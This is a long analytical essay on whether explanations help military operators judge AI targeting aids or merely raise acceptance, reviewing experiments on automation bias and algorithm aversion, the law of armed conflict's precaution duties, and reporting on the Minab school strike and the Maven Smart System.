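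Response time is easy to record, but operators may decide slowly because they are careful or because they are confused. To measure workload, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other factors after a task. These measures show the burden an explanation puts on operators. To see whether the explanation helps, researchers need to count how often operators accept the aid's advice when it's right and, separately, when it's wrong.

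Suppose that an experiment produces these results:

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Sensitivity to the aid's errors (d′) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Response criterion | −0.42 | −0.90 |

The explanation has made operators much readier to say yes and slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. (The drop in d′ is too small to make much of. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) notes that the usual formulas assume equal variance, meaning that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of case, and a modest departure from that could produce a difference of 0.08.)

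If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, the share of final decisions that are right, or team accuracy, is:

team accuracy = *r* × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − *r*) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

where *r* is the aid's reliability.

- If the aid is right 80% of the time, team accuracy with the score alone is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. With the explanation it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.
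- If the aid is right 60% of the time, team accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% with the score alone, and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% with the explanation.

So researchers would report that the explanation helps if they tested only the better aid, or harms if they tested only the worse one, even though operators treated the advice the same way in both experiments. The explanation helps when the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time and harms when it is right less often. In practice, people may accept less advice from a worse aid, so researchers need to test several levels of reliability instead of testing one and calculating the results for the others.

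Even in the favourable result, operators with either display were right less often than if they had accepted everything from the better aid, which would have made them right 80% of the time. The two kinds of mistake may also differ in seriousness. Per 100 identifications from the better aid, the explanation cuts wrongly rejected launchers from 16 to 8 but raises wrongly accepted vehicles from 10 to 14. If a wrong strike is more than twice as bad as a missed launcher, the explanation does more harm than good, despite the higher accuracy.

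*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses advice-taking in the same way. In its model, accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. A real experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in the table. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People successfully overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against reading the overall improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

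### Asking for the operator's own answer first

Counting acceptances still leaves out what the operator would have decided without the aid. An analyst who already thinks that the vehicle is a launcher will "accept" the label whatever the display shows. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, and calculate two ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

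- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person changed to match right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

In 100 identifications from the better aid with the score alone, operators accept 64 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. If they had already answered 60 of the 80 correctly before seeing the advice, the aid corrected only 4 of their 20 mistakes. Their relative AI reliance is then 20%, although they accepted 80% of the right advice. If they had also already made 8 of the 10 mistakes they accepted, the aid changed only 2 of their 12 right answers to wrong ones. Their relative self-reliance is then 10 out of 12, or 83%, and most of the apparent overreliance is the operators' own error.

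Across ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). Explanations can also move these two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only one of the ratios would have been misleading.

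Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This improves measurement but changes the task, because most targeting displays draw the box before the analyst has formed an opinion. The students at Fort Sill treated the aid's answer differently when they saw it after giving their own.

### Why a result may not carry over

Most of this research tests people who don't do the job. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers. Students can show how people in general react to a heat map, but they can't contribute knowledge that the aid lacks. They may also learn things from the shading that an expert already knows. Trials with serving personnel avoid this problem but are usually tiny, with six pilots or twelve analysts, so they often can't distinguish a useless explanation from a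 moderately useful one.

The AI is often simulated too, as it was in seven of the 22 studies. Lai and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes write explanations by hand to save effort and keep control, and that these can differ from what real explanation methods produce. If researchers draw a heat map by hand so that it neatly covers the launch tube, they may be testing an explanation that no current network can give.

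Targets also appear too often in tests, as in the Fort Sill slides and See and colleagues' radar pictures. By the formula given earlier, a person with a d′ of 2 should have a criterion of 0 if half of the objects are targets and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If only 1 object in 100 is a target, the best criterion is about 2.3, so the person should say yes only on very strong evidence. An explanation that makes people readier to say yes could therefore be disastrous when targets are this rare, even if it is harmless when half of the objects are targets.

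Some scenarios have no right answer, such as a radar track that could be either an attack or a lost airliner. Experimenters can then measure only how quickly participants decide, how confident they are, or whether they agree with a panel of experts. A display that leads participants to repeat the experts' mistakes would score well on agreement.

Nobody dies when a participant in an experiment makes a mistake. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice when the right answer is worth the effort of checking, so a bored participant in an online survey may accept advice that an analyst would question before a strike. But fear and time pressure could just as well make people rely on wrong advice more, and no ethical experiment can fully reproduce them. Researchers can reproduce ordinary disruption. In one set of experiments that interrupted people during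 a simulated defence task, two decision aids made performance worse than having no aid, possibly because participants had narrowed their attention to part of the display.

### The drone operators

A trial at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory avoided several of these problems and shows how hard the rest are to overcome. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) needed a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust before they could study what affects it. They tried the obvious method, which was to change how often an aid is right.

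The 22 participants were trained operators of the army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. Each spent an hour in the army's simulator searching for an important target in an area busy with civilians. Meanwhile, an aid sent alerts, without explanations, that gave the locations of suspected armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

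Neither of the two established trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups (*p* = 0.77 and 0.82). The first *p* value is reported with a *t* of 3.0, which would be a large difference, but a *t* of 0.30 would fit. On two individual questions, however, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain. But the questionnaires contained many questions, and a few differences are likely to appear by chance.

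The researchers also recorded how operators used the aid, including how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but they don't report the results. So the trial can't show whether operators used a less reliable aid less often. The instructions may have reduced any effect, because an operator who has to check every alert can do the job properly without deciding how much to trust the aid.

The most tired operators had the largest gap in trust between the good aid and the poor one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that fatigue makes people more sensitive to an aid's failures. That may be true, but with 22 people divided by two aids and three levels of fatigue, the average group had fewer than four people. The participants were also all tired to some degree, since they took part in the evening after working 12 hours or more.

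The researchers had planned for 34 participants, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment. That would have been about enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation, which they expected from earlier research. The difference they found was less than a fifth of that. A common rule of thumb is that the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the expected difference in standard deviations, so detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 400 operators per group. If lowering reliability from 90% to 70% barely changes scores on a trust questionnaire, changing the display probably won't change them much either.

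### A fair comparison

Lai and colleagues note that individual studies tend to test only a few kinds of assistance. An experiment that compared all the forms of explanation would need to test the two main ones, a description of the system and reasons shown on the screen, both separately and together. Some analysts would learn the description beforehand and others would not, because nobody can unlearn it halfway through. Every analyst would work some blocks of pictures with reasons and some without, in varied order. The four combinations would be the score alone, the score with reasons, the score with a description, and the score with both. In further blocks, analysts would have no aid, or would see evidence for several possibilities without a recommendation.

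The other requirements follow from the problems above:

- The participants are serving analysts who have practised with each display.
- The aid is a real network with real explanations, and every group gets the same labels and scores for the same pictures.
- Separate groups use a more reliable and a less reliable aid. The scores should be equally good at separating right identifications from wrong ones, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that this can matter as much as the aid's accuracy.
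- The aid's mistakes are of several known kinds: a tanker that it often confuses with a launcher, a pipe that it takes for a cylinder, a new type of vehicle, a case where an intelligence report contradicts the picture, and a launcher that it fails to mark. Each view predicts that its own remedy will work best on some of these.
- One set of blocks has a placebo, such as a heat map with random shading. Berger and colleagues' data include an experiment with one. If random shading raises acceptance as much as real shading does, the content of the explanation isn't responsible.
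- Some blocks allow 20 seconds per vehicle and others several minutes.
- Researchers know what every vehicle was, and decide before the experiment how serious each kind of mistake is.
- They report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, along with time, workload, what people opened and what they said they wanted.

A comparison of displays would be limited mainly by how few mistakes the aid makes. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of wrong identifications that analysts accept, researchers need roughly 93 decisions on wrong identifications with each display, and more if the same few people make them all. That means 465 decisions in total per display if the aid is right 80% of the time, and 1,860 if it is right 95% of the time. Researchers could run the main comparison with extra mistakes and plenty of targets, then have some of the analysts work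 a long, dull shift in which both are rare, to see whether the best display still performs best.

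## Whether explanations improve judgement or only acceptance

An explanation that makes operators accept more of a targeting aid's recommendations may do good or harm, depending on whether they already rely on the aid too much or too little. If they approve nearly everything it proposes (automation bias), greater acceptance means more wrong strikes. Greater acceptance could be an improvement if they reject sound advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion), even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The dispute over explanations is therefore partly about which of these problems is more common in targeting.

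Writers on law and ethics mostly assume that operators are prone to automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often assume this without evidence, and that they overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high. He is a law lecturer at the University of Haifa and helped to run the largest of the experiments described here.

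### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's plan for the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated decisions in which participants assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the analysts because of concerns about the AI's limits and who answers for its mistakes.

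In Shereshevsky's study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

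The "explainable AI" features to which the abstract attributes the change seem to have been simpler than a heat map or an account of the algorithm's reasoning. A reader's summary, posted below the abstract on Schneier's security blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026), describes strike scenarios with three points of source data. That is closer to the raw data that air-defence officers asked for than to an explanation of how a model works. An officer can ask whether three facts are enough to justify a strike, but as with the phone records discussed earlier, all three may be true of someone who belongs to no armed group.

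According to the same summary, both experiments compared the AI with human analysts, but only one showed participants the source data. If so, participants weren't randomly assigned to see the data, and other differences between the experiments may partly explain why the gap closed.

It also matters how the gap closed. These approval rates are invented, but either of the last two rows would fit the finding:

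| | On the analysts' word | On the aid's word |
|---|---|---|
| Without source data | 60% | 45% |
| With source data, if participants became less wary of the aid | 60% | 60% |
| With source data, if participants became more critical of the analysts | 45% | 45% |

The explanation leads to more strikes in one case and fewer in the other. The abstract's claim that the features promote "more thoughtful evaluations" could be true in both cases.

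Neither pattern would show better judgement. Researchers can measure that only if the scenarios have correct answers. For example, they could include civilians whom the AI had misidentified as targets, and count how often participants approved them. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary both report willingness to approve, and neither mentions a correct answer to any scenario. Correct answers are harder to define for collateral damage, because two officers can agree on who the target is and still disagree about how much harm to civilians the strike would justify. The study is therefore good evidence that source information changes approval, but not that it helps people tell a real target from a false one.

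According to the reader's summary, higher approval also went with factors unrelated to the target, including vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics. An explanation could likewise raise or lower approval without participants learning anything about the evidence.

The finding doesn't rule out automation bias either. The researchers compared reliance on the aid with reliance on human analysts, not with the level of reliance that the aid's accuracy warranted. Suppose that personnel approve 60% of the targets that analysts identify and 45% of those that the aid identifies, but only 20% of the aid's targets are real. They trust the aid less than the analysts and still approve far too many of its targets. If 90% of the aid's targets are real, the same 45% is much too low. Without knowing the aid's accuracy, nobody can tell whether personnel rely on it too much or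 too little.

### Cadets who could change their answer

The West Point experiment did have correct answers. Kahn and colleagues taught participants to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to check the answer, but some of the harder pictures completely hid one of the three features.

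In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. They learned only whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions or was still being tested. This one-sentence system description came with no score and no reasons.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the easier rounds in which a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). About half of the advice was wrong, at random, so the rates for wrong advice alone are about twice as high. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, experience of AI and trust in it, the researchers estimated these rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

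The difference is clear, but the cadets' training in AI may not have caused it. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who can see that an aircraft has the enemy's tail have good reason to ignore advice that it is friendly. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

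The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 229 of the same 516 rounds (44.4%) and the public in 718 of 1,592 (45.1%). On these figures, aversion was about 11 times as common as automation bias among the cadets. But the count probably includes many people who agreed with the AI from the start:

- The article says that it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.
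- The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds, almost the same as the 516 in the count, so the researchers can't have removed many rounds in which the AI agreed.
- About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, had right advice. If cadets had rejected it in 229 of them, they would have rejected 89% of right advice.
- If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, the AI simply confirmed them in about 199 of those 258 rounds, and they had nothing to change.

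Most of the apparent aversion may therefore be cadets keeping a right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The article's summary tables put the rate of changed answers at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its discussion gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

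The study is more informative about descriptions of a system than about explanations. The cadets were more willing to follow one adviser because a single sentence described it as "well-tested". A reassuring description that nobody had checked could mislead them just as easily.

### Puzzles with known answers

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates acceptance from judgement most clearly, although its task was not military. It used visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing panel from eight options.

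In one study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation for that answer. The explanation was either a heat map made by occlusion or text written by a language model.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

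Students' accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. This is almost exactly what sceptics predict. In rounds where the AI was wrong and the student had first disagreed with it, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. However, 27 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Nobody got a third chance to answer without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle for longer.

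Confidence in oneself can look like aversion to an algorithm. When the same students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if their confidence in their own answer was lowest and 36% of the time if it was highest. An expert who is sure of an identification may likewise ignore the aid without being averse to algorithms.

In the larger puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues put 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without help. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with its probability for each option, a heat map, or a language model's explanation. Everyone attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them.

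Students without help got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from the AI's answers. The differences among the four groups could easily have been chance, and no group did appreciably better than the 60% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a student rejected and replaced with the right one. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong answers, giving 80 chances to recover. Students shown the language model's explanation recovered in 13 cases (16.2%), and those shown probabilities recovered in 30 (37.5%). The group shown only the answer and the group shown the heat map fell between these two.

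Despite the gap of 13 to 30, the differences across the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The groups also didn't all use the same AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, produced both the answers and the explanations for the text group. DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, produced the answers for the groups with heat maps and probabilities. Some of the mistakes may therefore have been easier to notice than others, regardless of what accompanied them.

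There is still a plausible reason for the order. A text explanation supports one answer, while a list of probabilities includes the runner-up, so a student who doubts the AI's choice knows which answer to consider next. If the AI showed "launcher 0.55, fuel tanker 0.40" for the vehicle on the road, an analyst who doubted it was a launcher would know to look for a tanker's hoses.

This difference is less visible in overall accuracy. The published rates imply that the group with text explanations got about 57% right and the group with probabilities 60.5%. The students with text accepted more of the AI's right answers (84.2% against 75.8%), which made up for most of the mistakes they missed. If students reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times out of ten, the text group would be more accurate overall, by about 77% to 72%, while still missing more of the AI's mistakes.

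Cohen and colleagues then ran a similar study with a very different result. They gave 80 students ten written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of the ten.

| | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
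| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the language model's explanations improved judgement as well as acceptance. Students accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and did better than the AI alone. This is evidence against the claim that explanations only raise acceptance. The most likely reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against a written question line by line, as Fok and Weld's theory of verifiability would predict. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the student has to turn the words back into shapes. Even so, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Probabilities helped little, partly because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

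Neither set of numbers will carry over directly to target identification. The participants were students solving unfamiliar problems, whereas an image analyst may recognise a launcher in two seconds. The AI was wrong 40% of the time, so students had frequent reminders to be careful. A puzzle also contains everything needed to solve it, but a photograph of a vehicle under a net may not show enough to identify the vehicle, and even a good explanation can't add details the sensor didn't record.

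The contrast between the two tasks is more likely to carry over. It suggests that an explanation works best in the same form as the evidence. For an aerial picture, that could be an outline of the launch rail or a measured length, and for a file of intercepted messages, text that cites particular messages. But unlike a logic question, which states all its premises, an intelligence file may leave out a crucial one, so a language model could reason flawlessly from the file and still recommend striking the wrong house.

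### More trust and less checking

Similarly, pilots in a NASA study trusted an automated aid more, and checked its advice less, as it became more transparent. Checking less can be reasonable if an explanation lets a pilot confirm a good recommendation at a glance, since it frees time for other tasks. But a pilot may also stop checking merely because the explanation is reassuring. Distinguishing the two cases requires a test that includes some bad recommendations.

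Explanations might also reduce care by giving operators something to blame. The Australian Army Research Centre says critics worry that the more soldiers can blame a technological aide when things go wrong, the less care they will take to prevent it. An officer who can show an inquiry that the aide cited three sources may feel safer approving a doubtful target than one who can show only a score of 0.87. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions in their own words.

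Participants in an Australian Army simulation, on the other hand, often gave the aid's data little weight. This counts against the idea that military personnel automatically follow a machine, but it doesn't by itself show that the participants were averse to the aid, because ignoring an aid is a mistake only when its data deserve attention.

### Why a survey may find aversion that routine use does not

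A survey participant considers a few cases with some care, using an unfamiliar aid they will never use again, but an operator may work with the same aid every day for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Ten aircraft or a few strike scenarios are too few for anyone to develop the trust that builds up with a consistently accurate aid.

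War can also make an aid look more accurate than it is. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes on an aid's recommendations and 10 of them hit the wrong people. If only one in five wrong strikes is discovered, the unit knows of two mistakes and has reason to think the aid is right 98% of the time. An operator who stops checking because of this record is acting sensibly given what they know, but is still relying on the aid too much. None of the surveys described so far gives participants such a misleading record.

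Survey participants also face no consequences for refusing to approve a target. No commander is waiting for their answer, and no soldiers are under fire from the target. Participants know that researchers are studying them, and may want to appear careful. But they face no consequences for approving a target either, so we can't tell from the low stakes whether surveys overstate or understate how often operators would refuse.

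Surveys of attitudes are even less direct evidence of behaviour. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes one from October 2023 at two US war colleges. Respondents read about a hypothetical war in which US forces used a new AI technology, then rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The answers can show which uses of AI officers find acceptable, but not how those officers would handle a long series of recommendations on a night shift.

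Procedures and orders may influence operators more than individual psychology does. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a commander orders analysts to pass on everything scored above 0.8, an analyst who distrusts the aid will still do so. This issue also arises in the dispute over Israel's Lavender system. Unnamed officers described checks lasting seconds, though Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues think that such reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. In either case, a survey of what officers would approve if free to choose would not predict how many targets their unit approved.

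The same person could also show algorithm aversion at one time and automation bias at another. An officer who rejects the aid's targets in the first week may have stopped looking at the evidence by the third month. An explanation might therefore overcome reluctance at first, when officers read it closely, but have little effect later, when they approve targets without opening it.

None of these experiments tests whether people fail to act because the aid hasn't prompted them. In the West Point study, as Kahn and colleagues note, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so they couldn't make this error. The Israeli personnel approved or rejected proposed strikes, a task that doesn't reveal the error either. The finding that they showed no automation bias therefore doesn't establish whether they would overlook a target, or a school next to it, that the aid had failed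 to mark.

### A result that would decide the question

The replica of the Israeli system could provide much of the missing evidence if its scenarios had known answers. Some proposed targets would be real and others false, and chance would decide which participants saw source data with them. The rival claims then make different predictions:

| Effect of adding source data | Approval of real targets | Approval of false targets |
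|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | Rises or stays the same | Falls |
| More acceptance | Rises | Rises |
| More caution | Falls | Falls |

The false targets would need to be of two kinds. In the first, the source data would contain a flaw that a careful officer could find, such as a phone that changed hands a month before the calls. In the second, the data would look sound, and only a separate report would reveal the mistake. In Chan's ship-identification experiment, the reasons given never included the decisive fact, and they did not help people catch mistakes. If source data reduced approval of the first kind but raised approval of the second, both sides would be partly right, and an armed force would need to know which kind of mistake its aid makes more often.

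An experiment as large as the Israeli one, with about 1,000 people in each group and one false target per person, would have a good chance of detecting a change in approval of false targets as small as about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 44%. If adding source data lowered approval of false targets by that much while approval of real targets held steady, it would be hard to argue that explanations only make people agree.

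That comparison would answer the question for officers who are new to the aid. For routine use, researchers would have to repeat it during ordinary work over several months, mixing targets they know to be false with the usual ones in training shifts. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Researchers could then see whether operators who have the source data still reject more of the false targets in the third month, and whether they still open the data.

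## What the law requires and what the pace allows

An officer needs time to read the source data behind every proposed target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions to get both judgements right.

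Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions that attackers must take. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the treaty, but both accept the basic duties as customary law.

- **Paragraph 1:** Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- **Paragraph 2(a)(i):** People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and "are neither civilians nor civilian objects". They must also verify that the objectives have no special protection, as hospitals do.
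- **Paragraph 2(a)(ii):** They must take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
- **Paragraph 2(a)(iii):** They must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians.
- **Paragraph 2(b):** Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
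- **Paragraph 2(c):** They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- **Paragraph 3:** If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The treaty does not define "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the word means what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. On that reading, a crew facing a launcher that is about to fire may lawfully check less than a planner targeting a building that has stood for years.

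Article 50 requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat the person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Neither article contains a number, so the treaty doesn't settle whether a 13% chance of error is too much doubt. A commander could use the threshold described earlier to choose a figure, but the presumptions limit that choice. A force that counted a wrong strike as less than half as bad as a missed target could justify attacking at a probability of about 0.3, which would be hard to reconcile with either presumption.

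### Whether these duties presuppose an explanation

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders can't properly carry out these duties unless they understand why an AI system proposed a target.

Sullivan thinks distinction is hardest when the target is a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting, because international law has no agreed definition of direct participation. A US Navy handbook therefore tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from the available facts. Sullivan doubts that a commander can do this without knowing what the system's output is based on. On precautions, he thinks a target is difficult to verify without knowing what information led to the identification and how the system weighed it.

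His argument about proportionality concerns systems that weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage changes during the campaign. Germany has stated that no abstract calculation of it is possible. If a system weighs them and nobody can tell how, the commander has lost control of the judgement.

Sullivan also thinks governments have lost interest in the problem. NATO's first AI strategy named explainability as a principle, but the revised strategy set no goals for it, and the US-led Political Declaration doesn't mention it.

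The counterargument is that courts judge whether the attacker's decision was reasonable, and Article 57 does not specify any form of explanation. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Commanders have long acted on reports from informants without hearing their full reasons. A commander may have done everything feasible, however the network reached its result, if they knew the aid had been right 95% of the time in similar terrain, looked at a second image, and checked for civilians nearby.

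The reply is right about the text, but part of Sullivan's argument still holds. An analyst who learns only that a phone's user belongs to an armed group has no picture to check, so approving the target just repeats the aid's output. In such cases the duty to verify probably requires the source data, such as the calls behind the identification. That doesn't mean the analyst also needs to know how the network weighted those calls.

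The argument about proportionality doesn't apply to a launcher detector, which doesn't compare expected civilian harm with military advantage. It would matter more for an aid that estimates how many civilians are nearby. An apartment block may have 10 people in it at noon and 40 at night, so a commander needs to know which time the estimate is for.

Adding an explanation may also change what an inquiry expects of an officer. If the system's reason for identifying a target is one click away, that reason is a fact available to the officer. An officer who approved a strike without opening it may find it harder to claim an honest determination than one whose system gave no reason. This gives armed forces a bad incentive to buy systems that explain little. An inquiry could counter that incentive by asking why the force chose a system that gave its officers nothing to check.

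The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol acknowledges that people who decide on an attack can't know the objective personally and must depend on what others tell them. But it says that if they have even a slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. The committee's 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* says that decision-support systems could help people comply with the law by gathering and analysing information faster. It also warns that over-reliance on them could lead to worse decisions, because current systems are unpredictable, hard to explain and prone to bias.

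The committee goes further on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 it recommended that governments ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For aids whose proposals a person must approve, the committee treats poor explainability as a risk but hasn't made it a ground for a ban. A new treaty may leave the same gap. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site The Intercept, notes that governments were deciding in November 2026 whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would exclude target-identification systems such as Maven.

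### What people need before a strike and after it

The person approving a strike must decide whether an object is a lawful target, perhaps within minutes. Someone investigating a mistake afterward usually has months, may already know what the object was, and wants to find out how the mistake happened.

| | Person approving the strike | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The picture or source report, and its date | Everything the aid received, including what nobody opened |
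| The aid | Its known errors in these conditions | The exact software version, its training data and its test results |
| Other people | Who has checked the target, and how | What each person saw, opened and approved, and when |
| Explanation of the output | Useful if there is time to check it | Useful even if specialists need weeks to produce it |

The strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children on 28 February 2026, illustrates the difference. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps planners choose targets. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. US databases still listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although satellite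 pictures had long shown a dividing wall, separate entrances and a playground.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. US doctrine includes a separate, optional step called target vetting to check the accuracy of the intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.

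Investigators needed the 2019 note, the history of the database entry and a map of which systems exchanged data to reconstruct this. The approving commander needed much less, since a line such as "military facility; picture seven years old" would have been a reason to ask for a new picture. (The seven-year figure is from the New York Times.) An explanation of why an aid had proposed the site could have truthfully cited the military entry in the database and made the mistake more convincing. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public maps and flag any conflict for a person to review, which might have caught this mistake.

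Records also matter for deciding who is to blame. Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that a person who can't engage critically with an AI's output is not informed enough to be responsible for it. In her account, poorly informed people are morally blameworthy only if they kept themselves from being informed. An investigator needs a record of what was on the screen to apply that test, because without one, an officer who ignored a warning looks the same as one who never received it. Devitt expects society to punish the operators after an incident, while the people who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

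### Five thousand targets a day

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, says more than 179 data feeds now enter the Maven Smart System. By her figures, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 a day afterwards. The military strikes far fewer targets than the system can process.

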